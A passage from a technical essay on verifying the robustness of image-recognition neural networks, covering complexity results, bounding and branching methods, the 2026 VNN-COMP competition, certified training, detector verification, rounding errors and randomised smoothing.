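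With one hidden layer of 100 units (ℓ = 2) and four inputs, the formula gives 100^4 = 10^8, which is manageable, and the true maximum is only about 4.1 million regions. A second hidden layer of 100 units raises the formula's value to 10^16. With one hidden layer and the 3,072 inputs of a colour thumbnail, the formula gives 10^6144, which far exceeds the 2^100 possible on/off patterns, so the number of patterns becomes the relevant limit. A small controller that reads a handful of sensors therefore benefits greatly from having few inputs, but the formula gives no useful guarantee for a recogniser that must withstand independent changes to every pixel.

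The relevant number of inputs can be small even for images if the specification allows only a few kinds of change. For example, adjusting contrast and brightness multiplies every pixel by one number and adds another. A verifier can treat these two numbers as the inputs and the photograph as fixed, which reduces 3,072 dimensions to two.

Froese and colleagues also asked whether a better method could keep the number of inputs, d, out of the exponent of n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for d if some algorithm solves it in f(d) × N^c steps, where N is the size of the problem, c is a constant and f can be any function. A method that took 2^d × N^2 steps would qualify. With ten inputs and a size of 1,000, it would need about a billion steps, compared with 10^30 for a method that takes N^d steps.

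Their proof that such a method probably does not exist starts from the problem of finding a clique, a group whose members all know each other. Suppose a firm wants a clique with one person from each department. The network has one input per department, and setting that input to a person's number selects that person. The numbers come from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21, in which no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum of two inputs identifies a pair of people. In effect, the network adds a point for each department whose input selects a person and another for each selected pair who know each other. With three departments, its output can reach 6 if such a clique exists and never exceeds 5 otherwise.

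The number of inputs depends only on the number of departments, not on how many people work in each. A verifier that was fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs would therefore solve the committee problem efficiently for any fixed number of departments. Theorists believe no algorithm can do this, an assumption they write as FPT ≠ W[1]. Deeper networks are at least as hard to verify in this sense, and probably harder.

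Froese and colleagues went further and called listing the regions "essentially optimal", meaning that no method can do much better than an exponent proportional to d. That conclusion relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which turned out to be false a few weeks after they revised the paper in September 2026.

### Cases that are easy to check

In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) found an easy case by restricting both the network and the question. Each unit in a binarised network outputs −1 if its weighted sum is negative and 1 otherwise. The question is whether the label can change when a rectangle of a given size covers part of the image, as a sticker on the lens might. In uniform occlusion, every covered pixel has the same brightness c.

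For a fixed position of the rectangle, each unit in the first layer receives a sum of the form mc + q, where c is the brightness and m and q are constants. Its output can change only once as c increases, at c = −q/m. Later layers receive only the outputs of earlier ones, so their outputs cannot change at any other value of c. A network with 500 units in its first layer therefore has at most 500 values of c where its output can change, and testing 501 values covers every possible brightness.

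In an example from the paper, the rectangle covers the last four pixels of a six-pixel image. The two first-layer units receive 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, so the breakpoints are −1 and −1.5, and three tests at −1.6, −1.5 and −1 are enough. Brightness is never negative in real images, so a single test would be enough for them. A 10-by-10 rectangle has 361 possible positions in a 28-by-28-pixel image, and checking a network with 500 first-layer units takes at most 180,861 runs.

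A digital grey-scale picture has only 256 levels of brightness, so a program could try all of them with any kind of network, using 92,416 runs in the same example. Binarisation therefore matters only if c can have unlimited precision. Froese and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks with an unlimited number of layers, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard, even with a single input. However, the restriction to one brightness value is essential. Goyal and Dutta also showed that if every covered pixel can vary independently, the problem is NP-complete for binarised networks too.

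Two-level lattice networks have easy cases because of their architecture. Such a network computes linear formulas, sorts them into groups, and outputs the largest of the groups' minimum values. The toy function max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), which equals x between 0 and 1, can also be written in this form. One group contains only the formula 0, the other contains x and 1, and the output is max(0, min(x, 1)).

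It is easy to prove that the output of such a network never exceeds a threshold τ. The output exceeds τ only if all the formulas in some group exceed τ at the same input, and one linear program per group can decide whether such an input exists. The proof for a network with 1,000 groups requires 1,000 linear programs, even if the network has thousands of inputs.

Proving that the output never falls below τ is much harder. A counterexample must make at least one formula in every group fall below τ, just as a satisfying assignment must make at least one literal in every clause true. With 100 groups of three formulas, there are about 5 × 10^47 ways to choose one from each. A reduction from 3-SAT shows that the general problem is NP-hard. If the network computes the "no pedestrian" score minus the "pedestrian" score, it is easy to prove that no permitted change makes the recogniser stop detecting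 a pedestrian, but it can be hard to prove that no permitted change makes it detect one on an empty road. The first proof is probably more important for a braking system.

Any continuous piecewise linear function, including the output of any ReLU network, can take this form, but it may need an enormous number of groups. If every ReLU network had a short equivalent in this form that a program could find quickly, verification would be easy in general. An engineer needs to know whether a lattice network of manageable size can recognise objects well.

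### The assumptions behind the theorems

Nearly all of these hardness results depend on unproved assumptions, and in October 2026 several widely used assumptions fell.

| Assumption | What it supports | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | No fast verifier is sound and complete for every network | Open |
| NP ≠ coNP | Some robust networks have no short proof of robustness | Open |
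| NP ⊄ BPP | Random noise in the weights does not make every network easy | Open |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | Verification is not fixed-parameter tractable for the number of inputs | Open |
| ETH | Listing the regions of a network is essentially optimal | False |
| 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses | None of the theorems about networks discussed here | False |

ETH is the assumption that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines it more precisely as the claim that there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves every formula with n variables in 2^(cn) steps, up to a factor polynomial in the formula's length. OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations in late October 2026. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the proof checker Lean verified a slightly weaker version of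 OpenAI's time bound, which is still enough to refute ETH. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed with an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) quotes Shiva Kintali's simplified version of OpenAI's proof, which refutes the hypothesis by showing that for every ε > 0, an algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n variables in about 2^(εn) steps. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 variables, the exponential part falls from 2^1000 to 2^100. The full running time also includes a constant and a power of the formula's length. Both depend on ε and may be so large that the algorithm is useless for formulas of realistic size. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) is about the formula size at which Anthropic's version becomes faster than older methods.

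The refutation removes the argument that listing regions is essentially optimal for verification, but it does not provide a better method. The proofs of NP-hardness and of hardness for few inputs do not rely on ETH. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* is an attempt to base lower bounds on that weaker assumption instead.

A fast algorithm for 3-SAT also does not automatically speed up other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples of graph problems whose natural translation into a formula needs about n log n variables for a graph with n points, which is enough to lose the benefit of the new algorithms. A direct translation of a recogniser would be much longer, because it needs variables for every bit of every intermediate number. If each ReLU needed 1,000 variables, an algorithm that takes 2^(εn) steps on a formula with n variables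 would beat trying all on/off patterns only if ε were below 1/1,000.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with a weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, and proves that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. Since the reduction from 3-SAT needs only four ReLUs per clause, this hypothesis would still make the worst networks extremely hard to verify. As a rough guide, it would rule out even a verifier that took 2^(k^0.9) steps for k ReLUs, which is about 2^4000 steps for 10,000 ReLUs.

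The 3SUM hypothesis is about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis is about finding the shortest route between every two points in a road network. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of both, based on a proof by an Anthropic model. The exponent in the running time for 3SUM fell from 2 to 1.9992, which would save about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors. Both problems are in P, so faster algorithms for them have no bearing on NP-hardness.

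These refutations are still a reason for some caution about assumptions that rest on decades of failed attempts to disprove them. Hundreds of studies had relied on ETH, but it was a stronger claim than P ≠ NP and had prominent doubters. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), one of them, the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams, said he felt vindicated after long questioning it in public. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field.

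P versus NP remains open, but the evidence has, if anything, moved towards P ≠ NP. Root.cz reported that after the proofs in November that VP ≠ VNP, the theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. Such a proof would establish that no fast verifier is sound and complete for every network. An engineer would still have to run a verifier on a particular recogniser to find out whether it is one of the hard cases.

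## What verification tools prove about image networks

A modern verifier usually begins by attacking the network. It starts from the original image and repeatedly adjusts every brightness value in the direction that most weakens the correct label. If it finds a mislabelled image within the perturbation radius, the network is not robust around the original image. If the attack fails, the verifier tries to prove that no such image exists. It computes bounds on the output of every unit, layer by layer, and divides the problem into cases if the bounds are too loose.

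### Bounds and branches

The simplest bounds are intervals that give a range for each unit's value. For example, a network can compute |x₁ − x₂| as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1, and adding the intervals gives an upper bound of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two ReLUs are never positive at the same time. The interval bound is too high because the intervals contain only each unit's range, not how the units depend on the same inputs.

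The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting on a unit whose sign is undecided. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first ReLU outputs x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1, and the second outputs 0. If x₁ < x₂, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The bound is 1 in both branches, so it is 1 for the whole square. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier recomputes the bounds in each branch, closes the branch if they settle the question, and otherwise splits on another unit. The method is complete for ReLU networks because the problem in a branch is linear once every unit's sign is decided.

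Every split can double the number of branches. Suppose a network adds up k such differences, each with its own pair of inputs. Their true maximum total is k, but interval bounds let each undecided difference reach 2. To prove with intervals that the total never exceeds k + 1/2, a verifier has to decide all k differences in every branch. That takes 2^k branches, which is about a million for 20 differences and about 10^15 for 50.

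Linear bounds make this search unnecessary. If the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, its output is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins the ends of its graph on that interval. The first ReLU therefore outputs at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and the second at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. The inputs cancel when these bounds are added, so the sum of the two outputs is at most 1. For k differences, the bound is k. The amount of branching therefore depends on how tight the bounds are as well as on the network.

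### The limits of relaxations

Intervals and linear bounds are both relaxations, which replace the network with looser conditions that the network always meets. A proof about the relaxation therefore also holds for the network. For a single ReLU, the line above the graph and the two pieces of the graph enclose a triangle. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, so no convex relaxation that treats each unit separately can be tighter.

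The triangle relaxation is still too loose for the network that counts satisfied clauses. Each literal unit's input ranges from −1/2 to 1/2, so the relaxation allows an output of up to half the literal's value. If every variable is set to 1/2, each literal unit may output 1/4. A clause's three literal units, multiplied by 2/3, then add 1/2, and the overflow unit subtracts 1/6. The clause contributes 1/3, the same as a satisfied clause. The relaxation therefore gives an upper bound of m/3 for every formula with m clauses, satisfiable or not.

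For the safe network with eight clauses on three variables, the threshold is 5/2 and the true maximum is 7/3. Intervals give a bound of 8 and the triangles give 8/3. Both exceed the threshold, so neither proves that the network is safe. Splitting on whether A is above or below 1/2 leaves the bound at 8/3. Splitting on B as well gives four branches, each with a bound of 7/3, which completes the proof.

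Some looseness of this kind is unavoidable if P ≠ NP. Linear programming solves the triangle relaxation in polynomial time, so if the relaxation were exact for every network, verification could also be done in polynomial time. Relaxations that cover several units at once can be tighter, but the same argument applies to any relaxation solvable in polynomial time.

Intervals also have a limit that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. If a ReLU network with one hidden layer computes |x|, intervals cannot give its exact maximum for inputs between −1 and 1. The network's output is a sum of terms, one per unit, and each term either never decreases or never increases as x grows. Let g be the sum of the terms that never decrease, plus any constant, and h the sum of the rest. Intervals maximise each term separately, so the upper bound is g(1) + h(−1), which must equal 1 if the bound is exact.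 Since g(1) + h(1) = |1| = 1, h has the same value at −1 and 1 and must be constant in between. Since g(−1) + h(−1) = |−1| = 1, g must be constant too. The network's output would then be constant, so it could not be |x|.

Adding units to the layer does not help. A further layer that caps the output at 1 corrects the bound for this range, but for inputs between −1/2 and 1/2 the bound is still 1 instead of 1/2. This is acceptable for a recogniser, because its bounds only have to fall on the right side of a threshold. These limits therefore do not restrict how many images a verifier can prove robust. They do show that a network has to be built or trained in a particular way for quickly computed bounds to work well on it.

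### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which 13 tools competed on rented computers of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, often a few minutes or less. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing if it reaches no answer, and −150 points for a wrong answer. For many questions, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the violating input, and the organisers run the network on it.

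α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. It had also won the 2025 round, which *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes. In the 2026 main track, it decided 3,164 of the 3,373 questions, many of which had nothing to do with images. Vibecheck, a newcomer that a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

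The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on the main image benchmarks, and on one benchmark made from logical formulas.

| Benchmark | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Reduced YOLOv2 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
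| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

CIFAR-100 consists of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in 100 categories, and TinyImageNet consists of 64 by 64 pixel pictures in 200 categories. The networks for them have 17 to 19 convolutional layers and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters (weights and constants). They are residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. One is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard design for image recognition. The tools have improved a lot since 2017, when Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on networks with only 300 ReLUs.

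Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that a network labels correctly and a verifier proves locally robust. It differs from the share of benchmark questions that a tool solves. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks left out images that simple linear bounds could prove robust. If simple bounds prove 50 out of 100 images robust and an attack breaks 20, a tool that proves 24 of the remaining 30 solves 80% of the hard cases, and the certified accuracy is 74%. If simple bounds prove only five and the attack breaks 65, the tool can still solve 24 of the remaining 30, but the certified accuracy is 29%.

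Results from SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, show that proving robustness takes more work than finding counterexamples. SuperSimple runs an attack and computes linear bounds, but never splits. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but no proofs. On the certified-training benchmark, both tools found 11 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also found 27 proofs and SuperSimple found none. The benchmarks exaggerate the gap in difficulty between proofs and counterexamples because they leave out the easy proofs. Still, the results fit the theory, in which a violation has a short certificate but robustness may not.

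VGGNet16, by far the largest network in the competition, has 138 million parameters and takes images with 150,528 brightness values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, and three other tools proved 15 or 16. But the properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image, and a network of this size is much easier to analyse if most of its input is fixed. The proofs show that size alone does not prevent verification, but they provide little evidence of how robust the network is when every pixel may change noticeably.

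The vision transformers are much smaller, with about 70,000 parameters. A transformer divides the picture into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should affect the processing of the others. This involves multiplying computed values, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The networks label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Even with a perturbation radius of one brightness step, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 questions undecided.

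A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions. This result needs confirmation because the benchmark leaves out images for which a strong attack finds an adversarial example. An unsound tool that answered "robust" every time would therefore probably get a perfect score too. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 questions and received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

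The traffic-sign networks are binarised, like those that Goyal and Dutta studied. Two of the three label more than 95% of German test signs correctly, yet no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of them. The sample is small, with only three images per network, each tested at five radii, but it illustrates that ordinary accuracy implies little about robustness.

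SAT ReLU tests verifiers on the kind of network used in the hardness proofs. Edoardo Manino created it by generating 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables and encoding each as a ReLU network. Four tools solved all 100. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 assignments, so the tools evidently did not try them all. But modern satisfiability programs solve formulas of this size easily, and larger formulas could be too hard for every tool in the competition. The result is evidence against a crude version of premise 2, which holds that no network encoding an NP-hard problem can be verified.

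### Networks trained to be verified

Branch and bound works best on networks that leave few units undecided, and certified training aims to produce such networks. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on the training pictures. Training for robustness would ideally reduce the worst loss that any permitted change to a picture can cause, but computing that loss exactly is as hard as verification.

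Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst altered picture that an attack finds, which may underestimate the true worst-case loss. Certified training uses an upper bound from a relaxation, which overestimates the worst-case loss. The network then learns weights that keep the bound low and for which a verifier can find a proof.

De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that plain intervals, the loosest relaxation, have proved more effective in training than tighter ones. Earlier research attributes this to smoothness. Interval bounds change more regularly than tighter bounds when the weights change a little, so gradient descent can follow them more easily. Networks trained on interval bounds alone are easy to verify but misclassify many ordinary pictures.

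Newer methods combine the two estimates. One method, MTL-IBP, uses a weighted average of the attack's estimate and the interval bound as its loss. If the attack finds a loss of 0.5, the interval bound is 3, and the bound has a weight of 0.1, the combined loss is 0.75. Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds only for a small box around the altered picture that the attack found. De Palma also trains the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained network, which improved the trade-off between accuracy and provable robustness on standard benchmarks.

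The certified-training benchmark in the competition is based on six networks trained with MTL-IBP. The networks have seven layers, and three are wider versions of the others. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The certified accuracies are among the highest reported in 2025 and 2026 for networks trained this way.

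| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

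This is the most direct evidence on premise 2. Although the general problem is coNP-complete, the verifier reached a verdict on 95% of the 60,000 questions, so most questions about these networks are easier than the worst case. The 2,994 unsuccessful attempts, which make up the other 5%, took about five weeks of computing in total.

Those undecided cases also affect the comparison between networks. At two brightness steps, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one. But if all the undecided images turned out to be robust, it would reach 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network. The wide network may well be more robust but harder to verify.

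Certified networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while the networks certified at eight steps label about 57% correctly. A pedestrian detector that lost this much accuracy would be useless, even with proofs. De Palma also calls the ordinary accuracy of the best certified networks "still far from ideal".

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) finds that the advances of recent years are smaller than researchers had assumed, especially at larger radii. Each training method has settings that trade accuracy on unaltered pictures against certified accuracy, yet researchers have usually published a single pair of numbers per method. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched automatically for each method's best trade-offs. They often found better settings than those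 in the original papers, so some older methods had looked worse than they were. No method is best for every trade-off. SABR tends to do better if accuracy on unaltered pictures matters most, and MTL-IBP if certified accuracy does.

Certified accuracy can also understate robustness. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and the share of images on which a standard set of attacks fails. The second figure can never be lower than the first, and the true figure lies between them. Salvatore and colleagues tested different networks from those in the table, and their most robust CIFAR-10 networks withstood strong attacks at eight steps on more than 70% of images, twice the table's certified accuracy. Adversarial training produces networks that withstand attacks well but that verifiers cannot certify in a reasonable time, so nobody knows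 how much of their apparent robustness is real.

Some certificates for large photographs rely on the Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. This constant is hard to compute for ReLU networks in general, but designers can keep it low by ensuring that no layer increases the distance between two inputs. The gap between the right label's score and the next highest score then gives a radius around the image within which the label cannot change, so the verifier does not have to split the problem into cases.

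*LipNeXt* (2026) applies this idea to networks with more than a billion parameters. On ImageNet, it improved certified accuracy over earlier work by 8 percentage points at a radius of 1 and by 3 points at a radius of 36/255. Another method uses random noise, so its guarantee holds with a stated probability. On ImageNet, it reached 32.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 and 72.3% accuracy on unaltered images (*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, 2026).

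Unlike the radii in the table, these limit the square root of the sum of all squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. In an image with 150,528 values, a certificate at a radius of 1 covers a change of about two-thirds of a brightness step to every value at once, or a change from black to white in a single value. It does not cover a change of two steps to every value.

### From labels to boxes

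A car's object recogniser has to return a pedestrian's position as well as a label. Detectors usually mark each object with a rectangular box. The standard measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union, which is the area the box shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Engineers commonly count a detection as correct if this ratio exceeds 0.5.

Verifiers generally cannot handle division by an unknown quantity. *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv et al., 2024) avoids dividing the shared area of two boxes by the total area they cover. It checks whether the shared area minus 0.5 times the total area is positive, which is equivalent to checking whether the ratio exceeds 0.5. Suppose the correct box measures 10 by 10 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but two pixels too far to the right. The boxes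 share 80 pixels and cover 120 in total, and 80 − 60 = 20, so the detection counts. If the box is four pixels off, the figures are 60 and 140, and 60 − 70 = −10, so it does not. Elboher and colleagues added layers to the end of the detector to do this calculation, then ran α,β-CROWN on the extended network.

One study tested detectors for handwritten digits, airport runways and traffic signs. In a comparison on 680 digit cases, its method proved 183 safe, found violations in 240 and left 257 undecided. An earlier method based on interval bounds was about 250 times faster and proved more cases safe, 240, but it cannot find violations, so it left the other 440 undecided. An engineer could sensibly run the interval method first and use the slower one on the undecided cases.

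The results depend heavily on how accurate a box has to be. For 100 traffic signs and a radius of 0.01, violations rose from 4 to 28 and then to 58 as the required ratio increased from 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.7. At a radius of 0.0001, the same increases reduced the number of proofs from 100 to 84 and then to 55. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a radius of 0.0001 is a fortieth of a brightness step, so the only digital image within it is the original. Most failures at that radius probably occurred because the box was already inaccurate on the unaltered picture. The detector's average ratio was only 0.73.

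All of these detectors look for exactly one object. A detector for street scenes proposes many overlapping boxes, and another program then removes duplicates and weak candidates. Elboher and colleagues did not formalise that step and left scenes with several objects to future work.

The YOLOv2 benchmark in the competition also stops before that step. Its network belongs to the same family as the detector in SMIRK, but is much smaller than the original YOLOv2 and takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. It proposes 845 boxes per image. The property holds if, after any permitted change to the image, at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. For a braking system, such a proof would rule out one way of missing a pedestrian, but the detector could still report pedestrians that are not there.

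### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most of these proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the computer in a car rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore compute slightly different scores for the same image.

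*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which rounding breaks a provable property. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), is an alternative to the ReLU, and for real numbers it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for an x three millionths larger. A proof that the function never decreases over the real numbers therefore does not hold for the program.

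The direct remedy is to verify the program itself with tools that analyse ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Alsmann and colleagues proved that limited precision usually leaves the verification problem in the same complexity class, but current tools are evidently far worse at the limited-precision version.

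A less direct remedy is to leave a margin for rounding. If an engineer can show that rounding never changes the difference between two scores by more than 0.001, they only need to prove for real numbers that the right label always leads by more than 0.001. The verifier must also account for rounding in its own calculations, for example by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, has a mode that accounts for rounding, but only on ordinary processors, not on the graphics processors that make verification fast. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for Lipschitz certificates, using image networks with 8 to 12 hidden layers.

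Rounding also caused trouble in the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that violated a specification only within a small tolerance, so both tools could count as correct when one proved a property and another refuted it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers no longer use the counterexample to penalise tools that claim a proof.

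Nobody checks the proofs in the same way, because a tool that answers "robust" does not have to supply any evidence. A mistake comes to light only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One benchmark contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find, and even α,β-CROWN received a penalty on it. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of having tools produce proofs that a separate program can check.

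## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

A proof of local robustness covers every permitted variant of an image, and under premise 3, no weaker guarantee is enough. The alternative is an upper bound p on the error rate, which an engineer can establish with a stated confidence by testing a random sample. The number of tests depends on p and the confidence required, but not on the size of the network.

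### Sampling instead of searching

If a recogniser errs on a fraction p of the images from some source, it gets all n independently drawn images right with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn), or about 5% when pn = 3. So if a recogniser makes no mistakes in n trials, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. With one mistake, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two, to about 6.3/n.

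A network that encodes a 3-SAT formula shows why a probabilistic guarantee avoids the coNP-complete problem. Suppose the formula has 50 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment. The network is unsafe, because that assignment pushes its output above the threshold, but finding the assignment by trial and error could take about 10^15 attempts. A tester who tries 3,000 random assignments will almost certainly find no violation, and will conclude that fewer than one assignment in a thousand causes one. That conclusion is true, but showing that violations are rare is easier than showing that there are none, which is what a verifier must do.

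Knowing how often a system fails is not enough if an attacker is looking for failures, because an attacker who finds one bad image can use it every time. For a car driving on ordinary streets, the frequency of bad images matters more than whether any exist. Yao's theorem about policies that may err occasionally does not rule out estimating that frequency by sampling, because it covers only error rates that shrink exponentially with the system's complexity. Establishing rates that low with the 3/n bound would take exponentially many tests.

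Sampling also avoids the need, stated in premise 4, to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, because people can label the test images. But the labels have to be right, and the test images have to come from the same source as the images the car will encounter.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to guarantee local robustness, so it also covers the images that an attacker would choose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee in its standard form. The method works as follows:

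1. Add random noise to every brightness value in the image, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on the noisy copy and record the label.
3. Repeat this many times and return the most frequent label.
4. Use the votes to calculate p_A, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
5. If p_A is above 1/2, certify that the majority label is the same for every image within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

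The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p_A) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p_A of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p_A is 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the original image, and altering the image moves the whole cloud. The network labels 99% of the original's copies "pedestrian" and 1% something else. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst case is a flat boundary between the labels, at right angles to the direction of the attack. With 1% of the cloud beyond it, this boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. The attacker has to move the centre to the boundary before half of the copies lie beyond it, so any smaller change leaves "pedestrian" in the majority. Since the network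 might have such a boundary, the votes alone cannot justify a larger radius.

This proof assumes nothing about the network, so the method works for networks of any size. The guarantee covers a new recogniser that decides by vote, so it does not contradict the hardness theorem. Deciding whether the original network is locally robust remains just as hard.

Nobody can calculate the exact vote over all possible noise, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* puts this chance below 0.1% for existing methods and argues that even this is too high for security-critical uses. It adds that a certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, and higher confidence requires many more.

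A moderate increase in computation can greatly reduce the risk of a false certificate. If all N noisy copies get the same label, p_A is α^(1/N), where α is the accepted chance of a false certificate. Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a billion, with the same radius, therefore takes only three times as many copies. The amount of computation needed before any such increase is a bigger problem. If a camera takes 30 images a second, certifying each one with 10,000 copies would take 300,000 runs of the network per second.

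### How much change smoothing can certify

More noise gives a larger radius for the same share of votes, but it also hides more of the picture. The results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius, show the cost:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

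Many newer methods first clean up each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found that the best noise level varies widely between images, so their *Dual Randomized Smoothing* also adapts the level to the image. One smoothed network chooses the noise level and another assigns the label. The certificate holds only where both results are stable, so its radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and their chances of error are added together. On ImageNet, the method improved on earlier ones by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

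The 2026 noise-based method in the previous section certified about a third of images at a radius of 1.5, a share between the 2019 figures for radii of 1 and 2. Ordinary accuracy improved more clearly and was 15 percentage points higher than for the 2019 networks at those radii.

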